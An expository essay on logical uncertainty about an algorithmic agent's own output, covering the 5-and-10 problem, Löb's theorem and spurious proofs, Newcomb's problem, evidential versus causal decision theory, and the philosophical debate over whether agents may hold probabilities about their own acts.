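# Logical uncertainty about an algorithmic agent's own output

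## The problem: choosing before you know what your own program will output

Logical uncertainty about one's own output is a problem in decision theory and logic. It arises when a program must choose among several acts and has its own source code, but does not know, while it is computing, which act it will choose. The source code determines the answer, but working out the answer is the same computation as making the choice. Karl Popper (in 1950) and Donald MacKay (in 1960) wrote about the human version of the problem. Starting around 2010, the version for programs developed on LessWrong, a discussion forum, and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit.

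The smallest example of the problem, from *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), is a choice between a $5 note and a $10 note, written as two programs. The agent program A takes no input and outputs 5 or 10, depending on which note it takes. The utility program U runs A and returns the amount A picked. Only money matters, and there is no chance, hidden information or second player. A should obviously output 10, but it is hard to write a general procedure for A that reads the code of U, works out what each act is worth, picks the best, and reliably ends up with the $10 here.

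An ordinary optimiser receives a function from acts to payoffs and tries different inputs, but A has no such function. Neither A nor U takes any input, and U already contains A, so each program has exactly one output, as *Controlling constant programs* (2010) stresses. If A outputs 10, then "A outputs 5" is as false as "2 + 2 = 5", yet A still has to reason sensibly about what would happen if it output 5.

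One way to compare outputs 5 and 10 is to replace A inside U with each constant in turn and see what U returns. A reader suggested this in response to Vladimir Slepnev's post *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010), which introduced the model with two programs, and Slepnev conceded that his more elaborate method adds little in simple cases. The shortcut fails when U also contains a second program, written differently, that provably gives the same output as A, because replacing A leaves that program in place. Demski and Garrabrant also object that dividing U neatly into an agent and a hole where the agent goes is most of the problem, and A has to do it from inside U.

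### A program that contains its own description

For any of this A must be able to refer to its own code. At first sight it cannot, because a text that quotes itself in full would have to be longer than itself. Programmers get round this with a *quine*, which Chandra, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Gauguin, Descartes, Bayes*, define as a deterministic program that prints itself. The trick works in English too:

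> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

An instruction can reproduce itself if one half is a quotation and the other half says how to rebuild the whole instruction from it. The quoted half doesn't need to contain another quotation, because the unquoted half says how to rebuild it. A program can reconstruct its own source code in the same way and, instead of printing it, search it or pass it to a theorem prover. For the general case, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) cites a fixed-point theorem by the logician Hartley Rogers. The agent program A and the universe program U can each contain a description of the other in the same way.

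So A can have everything that bears on which note it takes, namely its own code, the code of U and the rules of arithmetic, and still not have worked out which note that is.

### Why A cannot look ahead by running itself

A cannot find out what it will do by simulating itself. If A begins by simulating A, the simulated A also begins by simulating A, and so on, so no copy ever chooses a banknote. A time limit does not help. If A simulated its own run to the end and then spent even one more step acting on the result, its run would be at least one step longer than itself, which is impossible. If the limit stops the simulation earlier, A learns nothing about how its run ends.

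Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, gives a more general result, borrowed from a 1965 theorem by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns. Each program that answers yes or no gets a number and a limit of T steps, where T grows with the length of the program and the question. Failing to answer in time counts as a no. If some method f could report, within the same limit, what any program answers to any question, we could build a program g that, given the number k, runs f to find what program k answers to question k and then gives the opposite answer. Flipping the answer takes almost no time, so g also stays within the limit and has its own number. When g is given that number, it answers the opposite of what f reports, so f is wrong about g. Any general method for predicting such programs must therefore sometimes take longer than the programs themselves, though about T² steps are enough.

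In his summary, Lloyd drops the word "sometimes" and claims that a time-limited decider always needs longer to simulate itself than to decide, which his proof does not show. Many programs are easy to predict, such as one that consists only of "return 10". Lloyd gives a counterexample from his own life. He would study the menu of a restaurant in Santa Fe at length, feeling that anything was possible, while his wife knew all along that he would order the half plate of chile rellenos.

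A proof about a program can also be much shorter than a run of it. Vladimir Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, points out that if A halts, A's own proof system can prove what A outputs. A designer can at best hope that A does not find this proof before it chooses. The regress argument does not guarantee this, and much of the trouble with agents of this kind begins when A finds the proof before choosing.

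### Announcements that the agent can read

Whether a more powerful program could correctly tell A its output in advance depends on how A responds to being told. Suppose A is programmed to read the announcement and then take the other note. If the announcement is 5, A takes the $10, and if it is 10, A takes the $5, so no announcement is correct, however powerful the program making it.

An agent that does the opposite of what is predicted doesn't need to be told the prediction if it can compute it. In *Computational Theory of Biological Function I*, a program named SPITE reads its own code, runs a program PREDICT on that code and does the opposite of what PREDICT returns. Any program used as PREDICT therefore gets at least one program wrong. If PREDICT is meant to tell which programs eventually stop, SPITE loops forever when PREDICT returns that it will stop, and stops otherwise. This is Alan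 Turing's proof that no program solves the halting problem. *Uncomputability and free will* (2012) shows that updating the prediction to allow for the agent's reaction doesn't remove the impossibility, since a program that can falsify the first prediction can also falsify the updated one.

The impossibility rules out only a forecast that is both correct for every program and available to every program. A predictor that doesn't tell A its forecast, or that runs for longer than A can follow, may be right about A every time. Demski and Garrabrant write that if you always do the opposite of what you hear, then either the predictor is inaccurate or it does not share its prediction with you.

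If PREDICT tosses a fair coin to forecast 5 or 10, every forecast is still wrong, because SPITE does the opposite. But SPITE then also takes each note half the time, so over many runs the forecasts have the same distribution as its choices.

### Not knowing what already follows

A's remaining uncertainty is logical. A sees both notes clearly and knows every line of code, so the missing fact already follows from what it knows, but it has not finished computing. More computing removes this uncertainty. If the lights were off and A could not tell which note was which, its uncertainty would be empirical, because it would lack a fact about the world that it could learn by looking.

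Ordinary probability theory has no room for logical uncertainty. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) shows this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies it, because 1 + 1 cannot equal 2 while the claim is false. By the laws of probability, a statement is at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect Bayesian reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without computing it. A sensible person who has not computed the digit would give the claim a probability of about 10%. To produce sensible probabilities like this, Garrabrant and colleagues built the *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical statements the way a market sets prices.

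In the banknote example, an ideal Bayesian that knows its own source code assigns probability 1 to the choice it will make and 0 to the other before it has chosen. Demski and Garrabrant add that an agent with limited computing power can still have this problem, since it may reach the same certainty by an ordinary proof.

In the comments on the forum version of Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), a reader named Shmi argued that an agent which has examined its algorithm and seen that it takes the $10 can stop there, because an agent that takes the $5 would be a different agent. Replying to a similar question, Demski said that a formal agent can be in the same position with the $5. It knows that it takes the $5 but cannot see that it should take the $10, because it makes absurd predictions about what taking the $10 would bring. Nesov replied that looking at your algorithm is only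 worth doing if the result can affect what you do, so the algorithm has to contain a response to each result it might see, including results that turn out to be impossible. That seems right, since "I will take the $5" is no reason to take the $5.

### Implication, conditional probability and Löb's theorem

To evaluate an action it doesn't take, A needs a formal version of "if I take it, I get so much". The simplest is the logical implication "if A outputs a, then U is u", written A = a → U = u, which is false only when A outputs a and U is not u. From U's code alone, we can prove both A = 5 → U = 5 and A = 10 → U = 10, and we would like A to use these statements. But if A outputs 5, then A = 10 → U = 0 is also true, and so is A = 10 → U = 1,000,000, because A = 10 is false.

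An agent can therefore have only true beliefs and still choose badly. In an example from a commenter on Slepnev's post, U returns 1,000 for act 1 and 5 for act 2. A module gives A 99% confidence that act 1 implies a payoff of 1 and that act 2 implies a payoff of 5, so A picks act 2 and receives 5. The second statement was true, and the first became true because A did not take act 1. Scoring the module by how often its statements are false would not catch the fault.

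Probability offers a different reading. The chance of payoff u given act a is

P(U = u | A = a) = P(U = u and A = a) / P(A = a).

Suppose A thinks it is 90% likely to take the $10. Then P(A = 5) is 0.1, and the probability that A takes the $5 and U returns 5 is also 0.1. The conditional probability is the ratio of the two, which is correctly 1. If A becomes certain that it will take the $10, both probabilities drop to 0 and the ratio becomes 0/0, which is undefined. The conditional probability therefore gives no payoff for the untaken act, whereas the implication allowed any payoff.

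The ratio is defined again if the agent has even slight doubt about which act it will take, and people often suggest that real machines always have such doubt because hardware can fail. Soares and Fallenstein consider an agent that is almost certain to take the worse act and would take the better one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Conditional on taking the better act, this agent has been damaged and should pay a good deal to be reset, so the better act looks bad because the ratio reflects the cosmic-ray damage.

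The remaining tool is a theorem about proof. Take Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers, as A's proof system. Since proofs are finite strings, numbers can encode them, and PA can express "some number encodes a PA proof of S". Write □S for that sentence. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, is careful about the difference between □S, a sentence that PA can use inside its own proofs, and "PA proves S", which is our statement about PA from outside. Martin Löb's theorem of 1955 connects the two:

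If PA proves □S → S, then PA proves S.

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if S is provable, then S" only for sentences S that it already proves. For example, if PA could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", it would also prove 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, which is Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

*The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, gives the intuition through a joke proof that Santa Claus exists. Consider the sentence "If this sentence is true, Santa Claus exists." Assume it is true. Then what it says holds, and its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. We have now shown that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. But that is the sentence, so it is true, and so Santa Claus exists. Löb's proof replaces "true" by "provable", which PA can express. Let L be a sentence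 equivalent to "if L is provable, then S", and reason inside PA:

1. Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then S" is provable too, because it is equivalent to L.
2. If L is provable, then it is also provable that L is provable. Together with step 1, this makes S provable.
3. By the assumption of the theorem, □S → S, so S holds.
4. Steps 1 to 3 establish "if L is provable, then S". That is L, so PA has proved L.
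5. Since PA has proved L, it can also prove that L is provable. With step 4, it proves S.

Löb's theorem matters for agents because a program that acts on proofs makes sentences of the form □S → S provable. Suppose A searches without limit for a PA proof that A outputs 5, and takes the $5 as soon as it finds one. PA can check from the code that if such a proof exists, A outputs 5. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that A outputs 5, so A finds the proof and takes the $5 without ever comparing it with the $10. The same mechanism can produce spurious proofs, which are valid proofs that an act has a bad payoff, where the conclusion is true only because the agent does not take the act.

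Löb's theorem can also help programs cooperate. Levine describes two programs, each of which cooperates with the other if it can prove that the other cooperates. Both cooperate, even though each seems to be waiting for the other in an endless regress. Peano arithmetic proves that a proof of "both cooperate" would lead both to cooperate, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and both programs find it.

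### Newcomb's problem with the predictor written out

In the banknote problem nobody disputes the right answer. Philosophers do disagree about Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes, and a reliable predictor has already filled the opaque box if and only if it expected the agent to leave the transparent one. Slepnev wrote the problem as a program in which the predictor simply calls A. In outline:

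```
U():
    opaque = 1,000,000 if A() is "one box", else 0
    if A() is "one box":  return opaque
    else:                 return opaque + 1,000
```

U runs A twice, once as the predictor and once as the chooser. Both calls execute the same code and give the same answer, so U returns 1,000,000 if A takes one box and 1,000 if A takes both.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an act by its expected payoff given that one takes it, using the conditional probability from above. An agent that learns it takes one box expects $1,000,000, so EDT takes one box. Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act by the payoff it would cause. In the usual formal version, as Soares and Fallenstein describe it, one draws a graph of causes, cuts the links that lead into the act, sets the act by hand and sees what changes downstream. The box is filled upstream of the act, so its contents stay the same. If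 p is the chance that the box is full, the expected payoff is $1,000,000p for one box and $1,000,000p + $1,000 for two, so CDT takes both whatever p is. In the code, CDT changes the result of the second call to A and leaves the first alone, a combination that no run of U produces.

A defender of CDT will say that the money is either in the box or not, and that the extra $1,000 is there in either case. Soares and Fallenstein report that many decision theorists apply the same reasoning to two copies of one program in a Prisoner's Dilemma. These theorists conclude that the copies should defect, which gives each a payoff of 1, although cooperating would give each 2. Soares and Fallenstein disagree, but they also reject EDT, using a blackmail example. In it, there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost an agent $150 million. A perfectly accurate predictor who knows whether the scandal is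 real sends a letter asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will not. An EDT agent that receives the letter pays because paying is evidence that there is no scandal, even though paying has no effect on whether there is one.

CDT never divides by P(A = a), so it remains well defined even when an agent is certain of its own act. But it requires a designated node in the causal graph that counts as the act, and nobody has said how to find that node for a program spread over transistors or several machines.

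Accounts of these problems often don't state what the agent knows about its own procedure. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies, Soares and Fallenstein specify that each agent knows the other is identical, but not whether it knows its own code or has time to prove what the code outputs. This matters because an EDT agent that has already proved it will defect has no defined conditional payoff for cooperating, so it can't compare the two actions. Ellery Eells argued in 1984 that EDT goes wrong in fewer cases than its critics think, provided the agent has enough self-knowledge. On his account, EDT's answer depends on what the agent knows about itself. Slepnev's version specifies that A can read all the code of both A and U.

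### What the designer of A has to decide

The designer of A must first decide whether A should hold probabilities about its own act, or should reason about payoffs and leave its own act out of its beliefs. If A judges acts by the implications it can prove, something must keep it from acting on the vacuous ones. One proposal, the chicken rule, has A take any act that it proves it will not take.

If A uses conditional probabilities, it needs probabilities for statements it has not yet proved, which logical inductors provide. It also needs P(A = a) to stay above zero for every act a. Occasionally taking each act at random ensures this, but it means A sometimes takes bad acts. The Troll Bridge, a test case in which the environment punishes the agent for acting on the wrong sort of reasoning, shows whether such an agent can reason its way into rejecting a good act. A designer who finds random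 exploration too harmful needs another way to evaluate the acts that A never takes.

The designer also has to decide which beliefs A should use to choose. A could use everything it has computed so far, or it could follow the policy it would have picked based on its earlier, less informed beliefs. If A is a universal predictor, which forecasts everything in its environment, it also forecasts its own actions, and the designer has to define what counts as a correct forecast of them.

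## Should the agent hold probabilities about its own act?

The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi say an agent should not hold probabilities about its own act. On their view, an agent choosing between the $5 and the $10 may assign probabilities to the weather or to what other people will do, but not to which note it will take. Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction.

*Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) distinguishes two versions of the claim that it does. The weak thesis rules out only probabilities of 0 and 1 for the acts an agent is still choosing between, while the strong thesis rules out any probability for them. Both apply only to an agent's own probabilities about its current choice. An onlooker may think there is a 70% chance that you will order the fish, and Levi lets you make the same prediction about a dinner next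 month.

### Betting on your own act

The main argument for the strong thesis treats a probability as a betting rate. If your probability of rain is 0.45, you would pay $90 for a bet that pays $200 if it rains, or sell the bet at that price.

Suppose that act a is worth 4 less to you than act b, and someone offers you bets that you will do a. One bet costs 10 and pays 15. If you buy it and do a, you gain 5 on the bet, which more than makes up for the 4, so you should buy it and do a. Another bet costs 4 and pays 6. You would gain only 2 on it, so you should decline it and do b. Both bets cost two thirds of what they pay. Someone with a fixed probability for a would want both if it were above two thirds and neither if it were below. You want only the first, because you decide whether the bets win. So you have no betting rate for a and, if probabilities are betting rates, no probability for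 a either. This is Rabinowicz's reconstruction of an argument that Spohn published in 1977.

Levi reaches the same conclusion another way. Suppose A, choosing between the banknotes, is offered a bet that pays $1 if it takes the $10. If the bet costs 99 cents, A can buy it, take the $10 and end up with $10.01 instead of $10. The same works at any price below a dollar, so the fair price is the full dollar and A's probability for taking the $10 must be 1. Levi then uses the weak thesis, that an act A is certain not to do is not one of its options. Taking the $5 is therefore no longer an option, and the rule "prefer the $10" has nothing left to exclude. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) concludes that you should do without probabilities for your own acts if probabilities are there to guide choices and rules of choice are sometimes to rule something out. He doesn't think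 that having such probabilities is contradictory.

Rabinowicz objects that Spohn's bettor has to be certain of doing act a after buying the bet, which requires being certain of choosing rationally. But someone who is certain of that and can work out which act is rational is also certain of the act, which the weak thesis forbids. Rabinowicz also points out, against Levi, that being willing to do two things together doesn't mean being willing to do one of them. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle is willing to swerve and accelerate, but won't accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. Levi replies that the agent controls both the bet and the act, so there is no room for doubt.

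Levi seems to be right that when the bettor decides the result, the price he will pay shows what he intends to do and very little about what he believed beforehand. But this doesn't establish the strong thesis. *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (Hájek 2016) gives an example of a bet that spoils the measurement. Hájek is very confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would still be awake at 5 a.m. It would be odd to conclude that he has no probability for falling asleep. In *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), James Joyce likewise blames a flawed model of how to measure belief.

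Rabinowicz also looks for a bet that would not influence the act being bet on. Suppose you agree on a price C and a payout S for a bet on your doing a, and the other party then decides whether you buy the bet or sell it. If P(a) is your probability, buying is worth P(a)S − C to you and selling is worth C − P(a)S, so one is negative unless both are zero. If you have no idea whether you will buy or sell, and you judge the deal by the worse of the two, you will accept only when both are zero, which means P(a) = C/S. The deal gives you no reason to do a or to avoid it, so it measures the probability you already had. It stops working once you suspect which side you will get, and you would reject it under Levi's own rule for choosing under uncertainty.

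A program can avoid the problem more simply. Rabinowicz considers a bettor who forgets the bet at once, but a person who decides on the bet and the act at the same moment has no time to forget. The designer of A can separate the code that estimates from the code that chooses, and never pass the bets to the part that chooses. In a logical inductor, the traders bet and the agent only reads the prices. So the betting arguments, which are doubtful even for people, have little force against programs.

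### Whether such probabilities are any use

Spohn also argues, without appealing to betting, that there is no point in having probabilities for your own acts, because you choose the act you like most regardless of how likely you were to choose it. Levi agrees, and calls such probabilities a useless epiphenomenon.

Rabinowicz points out that EDT needs only the probability of each payoff given each act, so it is not necessarily a counterexample, even though the ratio from the previous section divides by P(A = a). An agent could have those conditional probabilities without having unconditional ones for its acts. Hájek, who rejects the strong thesis, also thinks we should treat conditional probabilities as basic rather than define them by the ratio. The designer of A should find this approach appealing because the agent would never run into 0/0.

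The trouble is that the gaps spread. If E is any event whose probability depends on whether you do a, then

P(a) = [P(E) − P(E | not a)] / [P(E | a) − P(E | not a)].

In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right nine times in ten, the opaque box is full with probability 0.9 if you take one box and 0.1 if you take two. If you think the box is full with probability 0.7, the formula gives (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75 as your probability of taking one box. A ban on that probability therefore also bans having a probability that the box is full. The ban is worse in the banknote example, where U returns whatever A picks, because A could not have a probability for its own payoff.

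Hájek adds that CDT needs some of the probabilities that would be missing if the agent held none about its own act. *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce 2009) works through such a case, from the philosopher Andy Egan. You have a gun aimed at King Alfred. Killing him is worth 10, shooting and missing is worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0. 30% of people in your position have a brain lesion that makes their hands shake, so they would miss. The lesion also makes people bolder, and 70% of those who have it shoot, compared with 10% of those who don't.

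CDT values shooting at 10 − 20 × P(lesion), which at the start is 10 − 6 = 4, so shooting looks better. But noticing that you are about to shoot is evidence that you have the lesion. Among people who shoot, 75% have it, and at that probability shooting is worth −5. If you now lean towards not shooting, the evidence changes again, because only 12.5% of people who don't shoot have the lesion, and at that probability shooting is worth 7.5. Joyce argues that you should act on these values only when your beliefs include everything you know that bears on what your act would cause, including which way you are leaning. Here that happens only when P(lesion) is ½, where both acts are worth 0 and you may do either. Reaching that belief requires assigning some probability to your shooting.

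Joyce finds two values at which the agent's probability of shooting could settle. It settles at 0.4 if the agent holds fixed the statistics on how often people with and without the lesion shoot, and at 0.6 if the agent instead holds fixed its estimate of how likely the lesion is given each act. Joyce leans towards the first but has no argument that rules out the second.

Spohn told Rabinowicz that uses of this sort belong to a theory of the process of deliberation, and that decision theory isn't one. His answer is fair, since his theory only specifies which choices are rational, but it doesn't help the designer of A, who has to write the deliberation process.

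### Which arguments apply to programs

Some philosophers defend the thesis by appealing to what it is like to be an agent. Huw Price has argued that while you are deliberating you have no evidence about how you will choose. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) takes up the same idea, holding that a prediction rests on evidence and a decision on reasons. In its example, neuroscientists who have a chip in your brain tell you that they will make you go for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them and predict the walk, with their word as your evidence.

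Hájek replies that people usually have more evidence about their own choices than anyone watching, such as a slight inclination towards the red wine that nobody else can detect. The program A has its own source code, which determines what it will do, so the claim that an agent has no evidence about its own choice is false of A.

A has two more reasons to want such probabilities. First, suppose again that U contains a second program that always gives the same output as A. Before A has proved this, it can reasonably think that the second program is 80% likely to take the $10. On the strong thesis, A would have to drop the 80% on finding the proof, although the proof shows only that the two programs agree. Hájek makes the same complaint about a person who works out what someone will probably choose and then learns that he is the one choosing. Second, U may run A more than once, as in Newcomb's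 problem. Rabinowicz mentions an absent-minded agent that can't tell whether it has faced the same choice before. Such an agent may need to estimate what it does on the other occasions, and since nothing distinguishes them from this one, the estimate also covers the present choice.

Levi's worry about rules that exclude nothing applies to A only in part. Hájek replies that you can be certain of choosing rationally without having worked out which act is rational, and until you do, the bad acts remain possible as far as you know. He cites Robert Stalnaker's remark that an agent which already knew every consequence of its beliefs would have no need to deliberate. A ordinarily doesn't know every consequence of its beliefs. If A proves early that it won't take the $10, though, Levi's problem returns. Hájek can say that someone who is certain of choosing the red wine is still able to choose the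 white. It is harder to say what "able" means for a program, since only one output is consistent with its code. The chicken rule is one response to this problem.

The logician Haim Gaifman argued in 1999 for a ban based on self-reference rather than betting or free will. He compared choices that depend on beliefs about themselves with sentences about their own truth, such as "this sentence is false". Adding a $1,000 bonus for choosing irrationally turns the banknote example into a puzzle of this kind. If taking the $5 is irrational, it earns $1,005, which makes it the rational choice. But then it earns no bonus, so it is irrational after all. Gaifman's acyclicity principle removes the loop by barring the agent from basing its present choice on beliefs about that choice.

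This argument carries over best, because programs can get into such loops. The agent in the previous section takes the $5 because it can prove that it will. But the loop arises from using the belief, so the principle doesn't require A to have no belief about its act. Vavova, replying to Hájek in 2016, likewise describes the thesis as being about whether you may take predictions of your own act into account. Price has also moved in this direction. By Hájek's account, he now allows an agent to have probabilities for its acts so long as they don't play their usual part in guiding the decision. Keeping them out of the decision is harder for A than it sounds, because A's beliefs about payoffs carry information about its act, as the formula above shows.

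Yang Liu and Huw Price argue in *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018) that much of the dispute is verbal. The thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction holds if a probability is by definition something you can measure with bets, but fails if you loosen that definition a little. They think Joyce's disagreement with Levi is over what counts as a prediction or an intention. So A can have probabilities about its own act, and its designer still has to decide what A may do with them.

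### Can a self-knowing agent face Newcomb's problem?

If A does have beliefs about itself, some of the standard test cases may never arise for it, according to an argument known as the tickle defence of EDT. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) gives an example in which your little finger tickles exactly when the predictor has put the million in the box. Once you have noticed whether it tickles, your choice gives you no further evidence about what is in the box, so EDT recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does. Ellery Eells argued that a thoughtful agent always has evidence that plays the same role as the tickle, because whatever the predictor relies on must work through the agent's beliefs and desires, which the agent can find out.

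David Lewis, who defended CDT, accepted much of this. He granted in 1981 that a Newcomb problem can't arise for a fully rational agent if rationality includes self-knowledge. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2023) cites this passage as the reason for saying only that causal decision theorists "generally" take both boxes in a problem like Newcomb's. But Lewis also thought that decision theory should be useful to an agent that is only partly rational.

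Brian Skyrms found a gap in Eells's argument. Suppose an agent's choice gives it less evidence about what is in the box as it becomes surer of what it will do. With the usual sums, EDT prefers one box as long as taking it raises the probability of the million by more than 0.001. An undecided agent sees a much bigger difference than that, so it leans towards one box. As it nears certainty, the difference falls below 0.001 and it starts to lean back. It settles just short of certainty that it will take one box, and never decides to take both. Huttegger offers other models of deliberation in which EDT comes to agree with CDT, and says the two conflict only when the agent expects not to be fully effective.

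A still faces Newcomb's problem despite Lewis's concession. A has not finished computing, so it is one of Lewis's partly rational agents, and Slepnev's predictor is right whatever A knows about itself.

### Problems that an agent cannot be put into

Abram Demski has turned the point about self-knowledge into a test for decision problems. He treats a decision problem as a process that takes a decision procedure as input, calls it one or more times with some beliefs and a set of acts, and produces an outcome. The problem is calibrated for a procedure if the probabilities it supplies are the true ones, given what the procedure has observed, when that procedure makes the choices.

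The smoking lesion is the classic case where evidential decision theory (EDT) fails. A lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Suppose 20% of people have the lesion, and that everyone with it gets cancer and nobody else does. Suppose also that 90% of people with the lesion smoke, compared with 10% of people without it. Let smoking be worth 10 and cancer −100. Then 69% of smokers have the lesion, against about 3% of non-smokers. Under EDT, the expected value is 10 − 69 = −59 for smoking and about −3 for not smoking, so an EDT agent doesn't smoke. An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) smokes, because smoking adds 10 whether or not the agent has the lesion.

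A CDT agent smokes whether or not it has the lesion, so all CDT agents smoke and 20% of them have the lesion, not the 69% stated in the problem. The problem's statistics are also false of EDT agents. An EDT agent given those statistics never smokes, and 20% of these non-smokers have the lesion, not 3%. The lesion could affect what such agents do only by changing their beliefs or desires, for instance through a craving, and an agent that noticed the craving would have the "tickle" that the tickle defense relies on.

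Newcomb's problem doesn't break down in this way, even when both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the large one only if the agent would leave the small one on seeing the large one full. An agent that would take both never sees the large one full, but we can still say exactly what happens when it faces the problem. The predictor predicts that it would take both and leaves the large box empty.

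Demski concludes that we usually can't blame a procedure for doing badly on a problem that is not calibrated for it. Lewis would object that people have mistaken beliefs about themselves and still need advice. Demski answers that a designer has no reason to build in such mistakes, although he grants that real agents are often badly calibrated and that a proper treatment would show how they learn.

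If A always takes the $10, though, calibrated beliefs about its own act must give taking the $5 probability zero, so EDT's expected utility for taking the $5 is again 0/0. Demski lists three ways to fix this.

An EDT agent can refuse to choose any act that has probability zero. It then never has to compute the conditional probability ratio for such an act, but whoever supplies its beliefs can make it do anything by assigning probability zero to all the other acts. Demski counts this as a real defect, because an agent that learns can get into the same state by itself. If it happens to start out believing that some good act is disastrous, it avoids the act and never finds out that the belief is wrong.

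Another way is to assume that the agent trembles, taking every act with some small probability, and to take the limit as that probability goes to zero. In the smoking lesion, if the trembles are independent of the lesion, 20% of those who accidentally don't smoke have it. EDT then values not smoking at −20 and smoking at −10, so it smokes, as CDT does. Demski likes this approach because it resembles learning from experience, and an agent that explores by occasionally trying each act puts it into practice.

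Or we can exempt acts from calibration. The agent's probabilities for its own acts may then be wrong, as long as its probabilities for what follows from each act are right. This is close to what Spohn wanted, since the agent chooses by what it expects from each act and ignores how likely the act is. But it is hard to say what "right" means for an act that never happens, because there is no frequency to compare the belief with. We could replace the agent with a procedure that takes the $5 and see what it gets, but this is the substitution from the previous section and has the same weakness.

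## Choosing by proof, and the 5-and-10 problem

An agent can also choose with no probabilities at all, about its own act or anything else. It searches for proofs of statements of the form A = a → U = u and takes the act with the highest payoff it has proved. Slepnev's early version, in *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, goes like this in outline:

```
A():
    for every proof of at most L symbols:
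        if it proves "A = a → U = u" for some act a and payoff u:
            record (a, u)
    return the act with the largest recorded payoff
```

In Newcomb's problem, A can quickly prove what each act pays from the code of U alone, so it takes one box.

This works, which is strange because A acts on a list of implications, all but one of which have false antecedents. The implication with the highest payoff comes true because A acts on it. The others could do harm if PA proved, say, that A does not take one box, since any payoff for one box would then follow. A could then prove that one box pays a billion, and would take it. PA would have proved something false about the output of a program that anyone can run, which is impossible if PA is consistent. A cannot use this argument to work out its own choice in advance, because the argument assumes that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove.

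*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives a tidier version called proof-based updateless decision theory (UDT). The updateless part matters only for agents that observe something before they choose, and A does not.

```
A():
    for each payoff u, from best to worst:
        for each act a:
            if PA proves "A = a → U = u":
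                return a
    return the first act on the list
```

No real program can run this, because checking whether a proof of any length exists requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program ever stops. Soares and Fallenstein accept this limitation because they want a definition of the best act, not a practical algorithm.

In the 5-and-10 problem, the procedure first looks for an act that provably yields 10. Suppose it checks the $5 first. Taking the $5 yields 5, so PA can prove A = 5 → U = 10 only if it can prove that A does not take the $5. If PA did prove that, A would take the $5, and PA would have proved something false. So there is no such proof, and A moves on to A = 10 → U = 10, which PA proves, and takes the $10. The same reasoning, which Soares and Fallenstein credit to Benson-Tilsen, covers other problems. If PA proves that A does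 not take some act, it also proves that this act leads to the best payoff, so A takes either that act or another that PA proves leads to the best payoff. A cannot take the act that PA has ruled out, so it must get the best payoff.

This protects only an agent judging its own acts. Suppose we ask the procedure to advise a program that always picks Low, when the payoffs are 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low. PA proves that the program doesn't pick Med, and therefore that picking Med implies a payoff of 3. If the procedure checks Med before High, it recommends Med. The procedure also needs a proof that some act leads to a good payoff, and there may be none if the environment is random or contains other agents searching for proofs about A.

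### Deriving the failure

The agents above look at every payoff for every act, at least up to a limit. A more modest design has a default act and switches only if it finds a proof that another act is better. Fallenstein, in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a MIRI workshop in December 2013, calls such an agent a *meliorizer*. Suppose its default is the $10, and let S be the statement

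(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0).

A searches for a proof of S. If it finds one, it takes the $5; otherwise it takes the $10. This looks safe because the $5 is not better than the $10, but PA allows the following argument.

1. If A = 5, then U = 5. This follows from the code of U.
2. If A = 5, then A = 10 → U = 0. A has only one output, so A = 10 is false and the implication holds.
3. If S is provable, then A = 5. This follows from the code of A, which takes the $5 on finding a proof of S.
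4. If S is provable, then S. By line 3, a proof of S makes A take the $5, and lines 1 and 2 then give both halves of S.
5. S. This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

A therefore finds a proof of S and takes the $5. The proof is valid and S is true. PA also proves A = 10 → U = 10, which is true as well, and the two statements about the $10 together imply only that A does not take it. But A leaves the $10 because it has proved that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing, and this conditional is true only because A leaves the $10.

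The first half of S is true whatever A does, and the second half is true exactly when A leaves the $10. S is therefore a prediction about A's choice, though it is written as a comparison of payoffs. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* points out that A's rule thus amounts to taking the $5 if it can prove that it will. As shown earlier, Löb's theorem makes this rule self-fulfilling.

Experience will not correct A either, because A expects $5 from taking the $5 and gets $5. *Decision Theories* (2012) notes that a spurious proof can only concern an act the agent doesn't take, since a proved payoff for the act it does take has to be the real one.

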